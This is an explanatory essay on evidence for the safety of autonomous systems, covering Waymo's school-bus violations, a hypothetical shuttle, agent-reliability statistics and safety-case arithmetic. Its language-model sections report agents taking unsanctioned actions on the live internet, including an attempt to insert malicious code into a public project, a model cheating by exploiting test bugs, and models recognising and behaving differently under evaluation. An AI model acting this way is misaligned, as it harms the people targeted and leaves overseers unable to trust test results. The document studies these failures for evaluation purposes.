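Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. But Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, referred in an email to Waymo to 19 incidents that the Austin district had documented by 20 November. Some may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reported six more cases in Atlanta since May. Any that occurred before the August release must have had another cause.

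According to a preliminary account by NTSB, the American accident investigator, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

This violation could have happened even if the software fix worked perfectly, because the system also includes the remote workers, the images they see, the wording of the question they are asked and the rule that lets their answer override the car's cautious behaviour. If Waymo validated only the software, it did not validate the remote assistance process, which could cause the same violation.

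Human drivers often break this law too. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers break the law before deciding on the recall. But comparing Waymo's vehicles with human drivers requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encounters, which a count of violations does not show.

### How a good average can hide a bad failure

When CBS News asked about the investigation into illegal passes, Waymo's spokesperson cited the company's overall record of five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That record may be accurate, but it is not evidence about the illegal passes, which had caused no collisions and so did not affect the crash rate.

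Even if Waymo's illegal passes of school buses in Austin had caused some injuries, its average injury crash rate would hardly have changed. Waymo's published rate implies about 11 injury crashes in Austin up to June 2026. If one in 100 illegal passes injured a child, the 24 violations recorded there by January would have added 0.24 injuries on average, or about 2%.

The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the passes were safe. Austin and Atlanta had documented about 30 passes, and 30 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of nearly one in ten. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could still detect and avoid people while driving past a bus, which is a reason to expect a lower rate. But a child may step out from behind the bus too late for the car to avoid hitting them.

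The same arithmetic applies to the shuttle. Suppose it meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 1,000, passes it illegally one time in ten, and injures a child on one in 1,000 of those passes. The illegal passes would add only 0.1 injuries per million trips. A shuttle that causes 0.8 injuries per million trips in other ways would still meet its target while making 100 illegal passes per million trips. The town could reasonably reject it anyway, because the violations endanger children in a situation where the law is meant to protect them. To rule out such a shuttle, the town would need a limit on illegal passes as well as a target for average injuries.

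Waymo had other failures of this kind in 2026. It disclosed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* (2026) reported that Waymo cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks that spring. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, but its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still entered active construction lanes in May. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have established whether freeway driving was safe.

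### Evidence that would have validated the fix

Waymo told NHTSA that it had installed the fix after "successful validation", but the recall report does not describe the tests. Adequate validation would have started by defining failure regardless of its cause, for example as moving past a school bus before its lights were off and its stop arm was in. Testing only for the recalled fault would have excluded the January case.

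Waymo could then have run the old and new software on recorded encounters with stopped buses, including encounters that had gone well. Replaying the failures would show whether the fix removed the known fault, and replaying the rest would show whether it introduced a new one. Each replay would have to continue until the bus had folded its stop arm. Replays are less reliable once the car behaves differently from the recording, because the recorded traffic can't react. Waymo would therefore also have needed interactive simulations and track tests.

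Tests with a real bus could vary the lights, the road layout and the direction the car approaches from. Ekbatani reports that Waymo tested its software on Austin's buses in December 2025, after the fix had reached the whole fleet. To cover the January failure, tests with a real bus would also need remote workers who answer under normal working conditions and don't know which encounters are tests.

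None of these tests measures the rate in service, so Waymo would also have to count encounters on the street. Austin recorded 20 citations in roughly 15 weeks, about 1.3 a week. Even if that rate hadn't changed, a week would have a 27% chance of passing without a citation. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all would take a little over two weeks without a citation, and showing a tenfold reduction would take about 23 school weeks without one.

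Counting every encounter would give a clearer answer. If Waymo's cars in Austin met 500 stopped buses a week, six weeks without a violation would be 3,000 encounters, enough to support an upper limit of one violation per 1,000 encounters. That limit would still be meaningful in a city with more buses. The cameras on the buses could provide an independent count for both robotaxis and human drivers, which would test Waymo's claim that its cars had become better than people at this task.

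To reduce the risk while this evidence accumulated, the district asked Waymo to stop operating during school pick-up and drop-off hours until the company could guarantee that its cars would comply with the law. According to CBS News, the district said that Waymo refused. Waymo could still have collected data on encounters during those hours by running a few cars with trained drivers ready to brake.

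### What a fleet's records need to contain

NHTSA's crash database was poorly suited to revealing the school-bus fault because it contains only companies' reports of crashes. The agency opened its investigation after media reports. Teoh and colleagues found other gaps in the database, including duplicate cases, partly redacted descriptions and no requirement to report mileage. NHTSA also raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025, so a later fall in minor crashes could reflect the new rule rather than safer driving.

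Records also need to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad traced false optimism to coarse logs. Suppose the shuttle's log counts every mistake at a school bus as one kind of failure. Before an update, it records 98 needless stops and two illegal passes as 100 failures. After the update, over the same number of encounters, it records 54 needless stops and six illegal passes as 60 failures. A cautious assessor might treat every failure as dangerous and still conclude that the shuttle had improved by 40%, although illegal passes had tripled.

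Recording violations without their causes could also produce a dispute like the one between Waymo and NHTSA. For example, 12 of 20 illegal passes might come from the recalled fault and eight from other causes. If the company removes the fault completely but then doubles its mileage, the next period could bring 16 passes, all from the other causes. Both the company's claim that it fixed the defect and the regulator's claim that the violations continue would be correct. They would need a record of each pass's cause to know what remains to be fixed.

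A company can't rely entirely on its cars to supply that record. If a car classifies flashing lights as off, its log may show a lawful pass. In the January case, a log based on the remote worker's answer would also have shown a lawful pass. The cameras on the bus, however, recorded the extended stop arms and all six vehicles that drove past them.

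## Experiments on language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. An agent built on one uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, to carry out a task over many steps. Suppose the shuttle's operator uses such an agent to answer passengers' messages, rebook hospital patients and refund fares. The agent doesn't drive the shuttle, but it could cancel a patient's ride to dialysis or pay a refund to the wrong person.

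The shuttle's operational design domain is limited to a three-kilometre loop, but the agent has to handle whatever passengers write. The operator could count past requests to its staff, but passengers will ask an agent for different things, and for more once they learn what it can do. Developers of such agents therefore have no agreed operational profile from which to draw tests.

Some users also look for failures. Suppose a certain wording gets an undeserved refund half the time and appears in one message in a million. It then causes 0.5 wrong refunds per million messages. If somebody posts the wording online and its share rises to one message in 1,000, it causes 500 per million, even though the agent hasn't changed.

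The agent's output is also random. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program always takes the most probable token.

### One run per task

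An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 independent runs without a failure. If the operator's agent handles 20 requests every morning, it will make a mistake on nearly two mornings out of three. To get through 95% of mornings without a mistake, it would have to succeed on 99.74% of requests.

The 36% applies to 20 requests drawn at random. If the agent repeats a single task 20 times, its chance of succeeding every time depends on how its failures are spread across tasks. Suppose it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 90% of the time on the rest, for an average of 95%. The chance that it completes a randomly chosen task 20 times in a row is then 56%. An agent that always fails on one task in 20 and always succeeds on the rest also averages 95%, but its operator could pass the failing tasks to a person. Running each task only once can't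 distinguish these two agents.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the spread with 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times. The table shows two of these combinations. The last column is calculated from the first, assuming that every task is equally hard.

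| Agent | Succeeds on an average run | Succeeds at least once in five | Succeeds five times in five | Five in five if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Both agents succeeded on five runs in a row far more often than the prediction in the last column, because some tasks were easy for them every time. But DeepSWE-preview reliably solved fewer than a third of the tasks it was able to solve at all.

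Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the results repeatable, because rounding and the way a server groups requests still vary. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and put the repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Across the 12 combinations, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between agents typically takes about nine full benchmark runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. A single run before and after an update would therefore miss a moderate loss of reliability.

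In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two benchmarks. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so a task the agent always or never solves scores 1. Consistency stayed low even in recent models, and overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. Most agents coped well with simulated tool failures, but many did worse when the team reworded the instructions.

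The consistency score can mislead, because an agent that fails every time gets the maximum score. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time at random also averages 0.2 instead of 0. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which every run succeeds. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that an agent solved 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them all five times. Even on those 12, the agent may be unreliable, because five successes in five runs are compatible with a 45% failure rate on a task.

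### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking challenge on two simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused to accept the code. AISI found no evidence of harm.

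AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, but 19/122 isn't a failure probability, because several actions came from the same run and, according to AISI, the actions clustered into a few connected behaviours. The table therefore counts runs with at least one unsanctioned action. AISI attributes two actions, both in one run, to GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Mythos 5, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. The intervals assume independent runs.

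| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The overall rate of 8% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, about 26 would probably have included unsanctioned actions.

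The runs were not independent either. One agent left messages and materials on a public website, and later agents found and reused them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* measured very little dependence between its agents' missions, but AISI's agents shared the live internet. If the dependence doubled the variance, the 122 runs would give as much information as 61 independent runs, and the interval for the overall rate would widen to about 3% to 18%.

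Even a correct interval would describe only the configuration that AISI tested. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave real people alone. Some prompts contained an error that made the challenge seem unsolvable within its intended scope, although agents misbehaved in some runs without that error. The public can't use the models in this configuration, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

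The result is much stronger evidence against the claim that these agents never act outside their task. One unsanctioned action refutes that claim for the tested configuration, however wide the interval around the estimated rate.

### Three scores for the same runs

AISI could easily classify an attack on a real project as a failure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, had a harder case in June 2026, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person.

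GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
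| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way testers score cheating can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves two properly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% (two out of four) if the tester discards the cheating runs. METR's estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks, and discarding the cheating runs left several of those tasks with no data.

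Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated measures something different. An operator who wants work done within the rules should count cheating as failure. Counting it as success may better estimate what the model could do if it ignored the rules, although exploiting a bug in a test doesn't prove that it could do the real work. Discarding the runs leaves only attempts without detected cheating, which are not a random sample of the work.

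The interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes both other estimates because it accounts for sampling error but not the choice of definition. Running more tasks would narrow the interval but would not make the three treatments agree. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

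Scoring can also go wrong when nobody cheats. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because earlier researchers had found errors such as wrong answer keys in the other 24. An agent could have issued the correct refund and still failed one of those tasks. Before testing its agent, the shuttle's operator would have to decide, for example, whether a correct refund counts as a success if the agent skipped the identity check.

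### Forecasts from the worst queries

An agent that answers millions of messages may do things that no test of practical size would reveal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behaviour from tests in which it doesn't occur. They used extreme value theory, which engineers also use to extrapolate from a vehicle's near-misses to crashes.

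The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be measurable even when it is tiny. The model assigns a probability to every token, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful answer gives the chance of that answer, even if the model never produces it in the test.

Next, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten queries with the highest scores. For the upper tail of many distributions, the score has a nearly linear relationship with the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If that share is 1/n, then

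ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten points, then extend the line to a larger n to predict the worst of n queries.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Moving from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by a third of its current value, to −2.67 and then −1.78. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not have elicited the behaviour.

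Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same predictions, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

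For safety, the most important measure is how often a method underestimates the risk. This method underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten. A more realistic test sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

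An operator may care more about whether any response at all shows the behaviour. For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The total risk of at least one bad response across many queries can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of a bad response give a 63% chance of at least one. Predictions of this total risk based on 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

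In all these tests, the sample and the larger set of queries came from the same source. People who want a harmful answer choose their queries deliberately instead of drawing them at random from that source. They can repeat the query that came closest, and a query with an elicitation probability of 1.7% has an 82% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. They can also learn from each response and write queries unlike any in the sample, which the fitted line doesn't cover. Ordinary users can cause the same problem by finding new uses for the agent. Jones and colleagues acknowledge not studying such shifts, and suggest building the sample from past usage or a small trial release.

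They also suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because their tests covered at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six. Ten points are not enough to establish that the line stays straight that far.

### When the agent recognises a test

A test can mislead even if its queries are as frequent as they would be in real use. The shuttle that stopped for the dummy's yellow frame behaved differently on the test track than it would on the street. A language model can also behave differently if it infers from the text that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

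*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models to tell them apart. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each developer's family scored highest. Some of this ability may come from recognising writing style. In a separate experiment, the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in the ratings.

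These models were answering a direct question. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from mentioning it and from acting on it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that signs of test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In both cases, the model may have recognised more tests or only mentioned them more often.

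A model's responses are a poor guide to what it has recognised. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched the internal activity of six models for a pattern that separated test questions from real conversations. They found one in every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that the model thought it was being tested. The strength of the pattern also hardly predicted which responses would mention a test. This doesn't prove that the models recognised the tests without saying so, because the pattern may partly reflect differences in topic and style between benchmark questions and real conversations.

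The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites contrary evidence. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mention a test often behave more safely. That correlation could have another cause, but when the Apollo Research and OpenAI team inserted or removed reasoning about tests, the model's rate of covert actions changed. Abdelnabi and Salem altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test, which made some models behave more safely and others less safely.

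Test results could therefore be too favourable or too unfavourable. A model may behave well because it thinks somebody is checking, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. AISI doesn't know to what extent its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

### Why more tests do not settle it

Let r be the share of tests that the agent recognises, and let f₁ and f₂ be its failure probabilities when it does and doesn't think it is in a test. Its failure rate in testing is

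r × f₁ + (1 − r) × f₂

Suppose the operator's agent recognises 90% of tests. It never misbehaves in conversations it takes to be tests, but misbehaves in 1% of those it takes to be real. Testing would show a failure rate of 0.1%. If the agent mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is 0.9%, nine times the rate in testing. More tests would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.9%, just as more simulated runs don't reduce simulation bias.

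An operator who knew that the agent recognised 90% of tests could allow for this. Of 3,000 tests without a failure, only about 300 would be informative about f₂, so the failure-free bound would be 1% instead of 0.1%, assuming those 300 resembled real conversations in other ways. But nobody can measure r reliably from what the agent writes. If r is 100%, the tests provide no information about f₂, because an agent that behaves well only in tests would produce the same results as one that always behaves well, however many tests the operator ran.

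Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often. By contrast, METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because they could be either better behaved or harder to catch. It thinks traditional testing before release cannot determine which is true without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

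Making tests more realistic would lower r. One way is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. Even after replacing the last nine messages, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that such conversations still carried traces of the model that wrote the original. Developers can check a test's realism by asking the agent whether it looks like a test, but an agent that says no may still not treat it as real.

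Changing a model's internal activity is a direct way to test whether it behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Because they had created the difference themselves, they could check that the adjustment revealed how the model behaved with real users. If a similar adjustment left the failure rate of the operator's agent unchanged over thousands of tests, that would be evidence that the agent's recognition of tests hadn't kept the rate low.

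This evidence depends on the adjustment removing only recognition. Heidari and colleagues found that strong adjustments could damage a model's performance, and one model returned empty responses. An adjustment that works on a difference the researchers trained into a model may miss one that arose by itself. As with explanations of a vision network, the findings are more convincing if they predict behaviour that testers can check.

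Records of real use avoid the problem of agents recognising tests, provided that reviewing them doesn't alter the conversations. Suppose the operator releases the agent to a few passengers, has staff approve every payment, and reviews 3,000 conversations chosen at random. If the agent misbehaved in none of them, counting any improper payments that staff blocked, its failure rate in that use is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The reviewers would have to check the payment records as well as the agent's own account. A rate much higher than in earlier tests would suggest that those tests were unrepresentative, although different requests could also explain it. As with the shuttle, an update or a change in use would require a new sample. Even without such changes, 3,000 conversations can't rule out a serious failure that occurs once in a million.

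## Combining evidence into a residual-risk argument

The shuttle's manufacturer has simulated scenarios, counted unfamiliar situations, compared two sensor channels and completed 200,000 trips with an attendant on board. Before the town lets the shuttle run without the attendant, it needs to know how much risk remains given this evidence. Engineers usually answer with a safety case, a reviewable document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a defined use.

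### A safety case for the shuttle

The case starts from a top claim, here that the shuttle causes at most one injury per million trips within its operational design domain. Engineers break this claim into subclaims that together imply it, and keep dividing them until evidence can support each one directly. They record the assumptions behind each step and any objections from reviewers. An objection stays in the document until somebody answers it or the town accepts it as part of the risk.

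Dividing the claim by source of injury is convenient because the injuries from all sources add up to the total. The table uses figures from the earlier examples, each treated as a 95% confidence bound.

| Source of injury | Evidence | Main assumption | Recorded objection | Injuries per million trips, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed situations, with everybody detected | 10,000 simulated tests in each of three classes, no failures | The simulator behaves like the street | Simulated pedestrians never hesitate | 270 |
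| Both sensor channels miss a person | 30,000 reviewed encounters, no joint miss | Somebody is in the way on one trip in ten | Reviewers may miss people in dark video too | 10 |
| Situations of a type nobody has listed | 12 types seen only once in 100,000 bus trips | People treat the shuttle like a bus | Children may step in front of it to make it stop | 190 |

The first row assumes that the simulator gave the software everyone's position, so the second row has to cover people the sensors miss. In the earlier example of two channels with the same hard cases, the channels jointly missed one person in 10,000. Supporting that figure takes about 30,000 reviewed encounters without a joint miss. The third row counts every trip with an unfamiliar type of situation as an injury, because nobody has tested the shuttle in such situations.

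The bounds add up to 470 injuries per million trips, and the table leaves out brake faults, closing doors and passengers who fall when the monitor stops the shuttle needlessly. The engineers could lower the total by showing that most collisions would be harmless. If the simulated tests ended without any contact, 470 is also a bound on collisions. If tests with crash dummies then showed that at most one collision in 100 injures anybody, the bound on injuries would fall to 4.7 per million, which is still nearly five times the target.

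The 200,000 trips with an attendant give a bound of 15 per million for all sources together, provided the attendant didn't prevent any injuries. A plain count of trips is therefore stronger evidence than the sum of the three bounds in the table. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that testing the complete system may be feasible where engineers can automate the tests or trust a realistic simulation. It describes road vehicles as a harder case because they interact continuously with many kinds of surroundings.

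### Adding and multiplying bounds

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances, so engineers can add the bounds for different sources of injury without assuming that the sources are independent. The sum is too high if two sources overlap, which is safe, but it may be too low if a source is missing.

The chances that the individual bounds are wrong also add up, as they did for the scenario classes, so the total must rise from 470 to about 600 per million to keep 95% confidence in it.

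When an injury requires several events to happen together, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each measured in the cases where the earlier events have happened. Suppose somebody is in the way on one trip in ten, both channels miss one such person in 10,000, and one collision in 100 causes an injury. The product is 0.1 injuries per million trips. But if neither channel detects a person, the shuttle doesn't brake and hits them at full speed. Perhaps half of those collisions cause an injury, which raises the product to 5 per million. The figure of 4.7 for all sources has the same weakness as the first estimate, because it applies one injury rate to every kind of collision.

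The 470 and the 15 are bounds on the same quantity, so adding or averaging them would be meaningless. The engineers can use the lower bound if they chose the method behind it before seeing the results. If they calculate both and then pick the lower, the chance that the bound they pick is wrong could be as high as 10%.

Two separate arguments for the same claim can increase confidence in it. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 0.25%. But arguments about one system usually share assumptions. Suppose 3 of each argument's 5 percentage points come from the same doubt about the operational profile. The chance that both are wrong is then about 3%, twelve times the independent figure. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Britain's nuclear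 regulator asks for two such arguments, called "legs", one on the quality of production and one on independent checks that include statistical testing.

The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s shows how engineers combined such evidence in practice. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that the reactor's shutdown software was initially required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down and engineers could make a stronger claim for it. The regulator accepted that figure based on the quality of the software's development and an analysis of its code. Extensive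 operational testing supported the figure only after the reactor was licensed.

Large safety cases are often modular, so that a supplier can argue for one part and others can reuse the argument. A brake supplier might promise that the shuttle stops from 25 km/h within a certain distance, if the road is free of ice and the tyres have enough tread. The shuttle's manufacturer can rely on that promise only after showing that both conditions hold in service. The same applies inside the software. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change to the software's predictions about other road users. A modular case would have needed a written assumption about those predictions, rechecked whenever they changed.

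### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose a panel of experts has studied the shuttle's design before its first trip and is 95% confident that it meets the target of one injury per million trips. The town wants to use that figure in its own risk calculations, as it would for an ordinary bus. How much difference does the remaining 5% make?

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked this out for an expert who is willing to state only a claimed failure probability, p, and a doubt, x, which is the probability that the claim is false. The expert has not said how bad the system might be if the claim is false, so in the worst case it always fails. If the claim is true, the worst case is a failure probability of exactly p. The chance of failure on the next trip is then at most

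(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp

If p is one in a million and x is 5%, the result is just over 5%, or about one injury in 20 trips. Making p ten times smaller would barely change it. Bishop and colleagues calculate that, to treat a failure probability of one in 1,000 as certain, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true value is below one in 10,000. For the shuttle, treating one in a million as certain would require 99.99995% confidence that the true rate is below one in two million.

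A shuttle that injured somebody on every trip would hardly get past its first morning on the test track, so the assumption of certain failure is too harsh. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, replace it with a ceiling that the assessor is sure about even if the main claim is false. If q is that ceiling, the bound becomes

(1 − x) × p + x × q

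Suppose the panel is certain that the shuttle injures somebody on at most one trip in 1,000. The worst case falls to 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 51 injuries per million trips. The 5% doubt still accounts for 50 of those 51 injuries.

The paper on inevitable doubt applies the same formula to aircraft. If assessors are 99% confident that catastrophic failures occur at most once per billion flights, and the rate cannot exceed one in 1,000, the worst case is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose approved safety assessments turned out to be badly wrong. They recommend studying how often safety claims in each industry have been wrong, and by how much, because nobody can choose x and q sensibly without such data.

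A second claim, for use if the first is false, can reduce the worst case. In a talk, Strigini (2025) noted that safety analyses often contain material for such "backup claims" that nobody uses, because it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. Suppose the panel believes that, even if the shuttle misses its target, there is a 95% chance that it causes no more than 15 injuries per million trips. The worst case is then

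0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 1,000)

or about 4.2 injuries per million trips. The second 95% has to apply in the cases where the main claim is false. If both claims depend on the same operational profile and the profile is wrong, both may fail together.

### What a clean record adds

Operation without injuries soon rules out the most dangerous possibilities. A shuttle that injured somebody on one trip in 1,000 would cause about 200 injuries in 200,000 trips, so a record of no injuries over that many trips makes that rate practically impossible. The worst case that remains is a shuttle dangerous enough to matter but safe enough to have produced the record. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues showed how to calculate this worst case for any number of trips without a failure. The table applies their method to the shuttle's target.

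| Confidence in the target before any trips | Worst-case chance of an injury on the first trip | After 200,000 trips without an injury |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.1 in a million |
| 50% | 50% | 2.4 in a million |
| 10% | 90% | 6.5 in a million |

These figures are averages over the assessor's uncertainty, and a low average doesn't establish that the shuttle meets its target. An assessor who started 50% confident that it does may still be about 50% confident after the 200,000 trips, because the record barely distinguishes a shuttle that causes 0.9 injuries per million trips from one that causes 1.1. The record does show that the shuttle is very unlikely to be a hundred times worse than the target.

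The initial confidence must also come from evidence other than the trips. If the panel reached 95% partly because of the clean record, using the record again would count it twice. The bounds in the safety case can't justify 95% on their own, since they allow several hundred injuries per million trips.

As in the earlier conservative calculations, the worst case never falls below the claimed value. Bishop and colleagues avoided this limit for an expert who thinks the system may contain no faults. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that a system fails on no more than 0.5 demands in 1,000, and this includes a 50% belief that it never fails. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst case is about 0.19 in 1,000. Such a strong belief that a system never fails might be reasonable for the shuttle's runtime monitor, a short program that engineers have proved correct, but it would be hard to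 defend for a learned driving system, which everybody expects to make mistakes.

### A limited release

The manufacturer can't yet show that the shuttle will cause at most one injury per million trips over its lifetime. It may be able to show that the next few months will probably pass without an injury. If they do, the longer record can justify a longer period of operation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this process confidence bootstrapping. They call the amount of future operation that stays within an accepted risk the confidence horizon.

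The idea predates driverless cars. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might amount to only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million. No test programme could support a claim about that many flights. The paper proposes that regulators initially require confidence only for about the first six months, when few aircraft of the new type are flying, and then use that experience to support confidence in the next six.

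Suppose the town accepts a 1% chance that the shuttle injures somebody during each stage of its release. As in the earlier calculations, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the shuttle causes at most one injury per 100 million trips. The assessor also gives full weight to the 200,000 trips made with an attendant. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the first stage can then have about 55,000 trips, which ten shuttles would make in four and a half months. If nobody is hurt, the second stage can have about 69,000 trips and the third about 86,000.

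During the sixth stage, the total would pass the 755,000 trips that the same assessor needs for 95% confidence in the target. Assessed at the start of the release, the worst-case chance of at least one injury before that point is about 5%. Ten shuttles would take nearly four years to reach that total. A larger fleet would reach it sooner but would also use up each stage's trips sooner, so Bishop and colleagues tie the fleet's growth to the confidence horizon.

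With 50% initial confidence, the first stage shrinks to about 7,300 trips, or 18 days. With no earlier trips, the chance of an injury on the first trip could be 10% even at 90% confidence. The town would then have no basis for a release without an attendant or some other protection.

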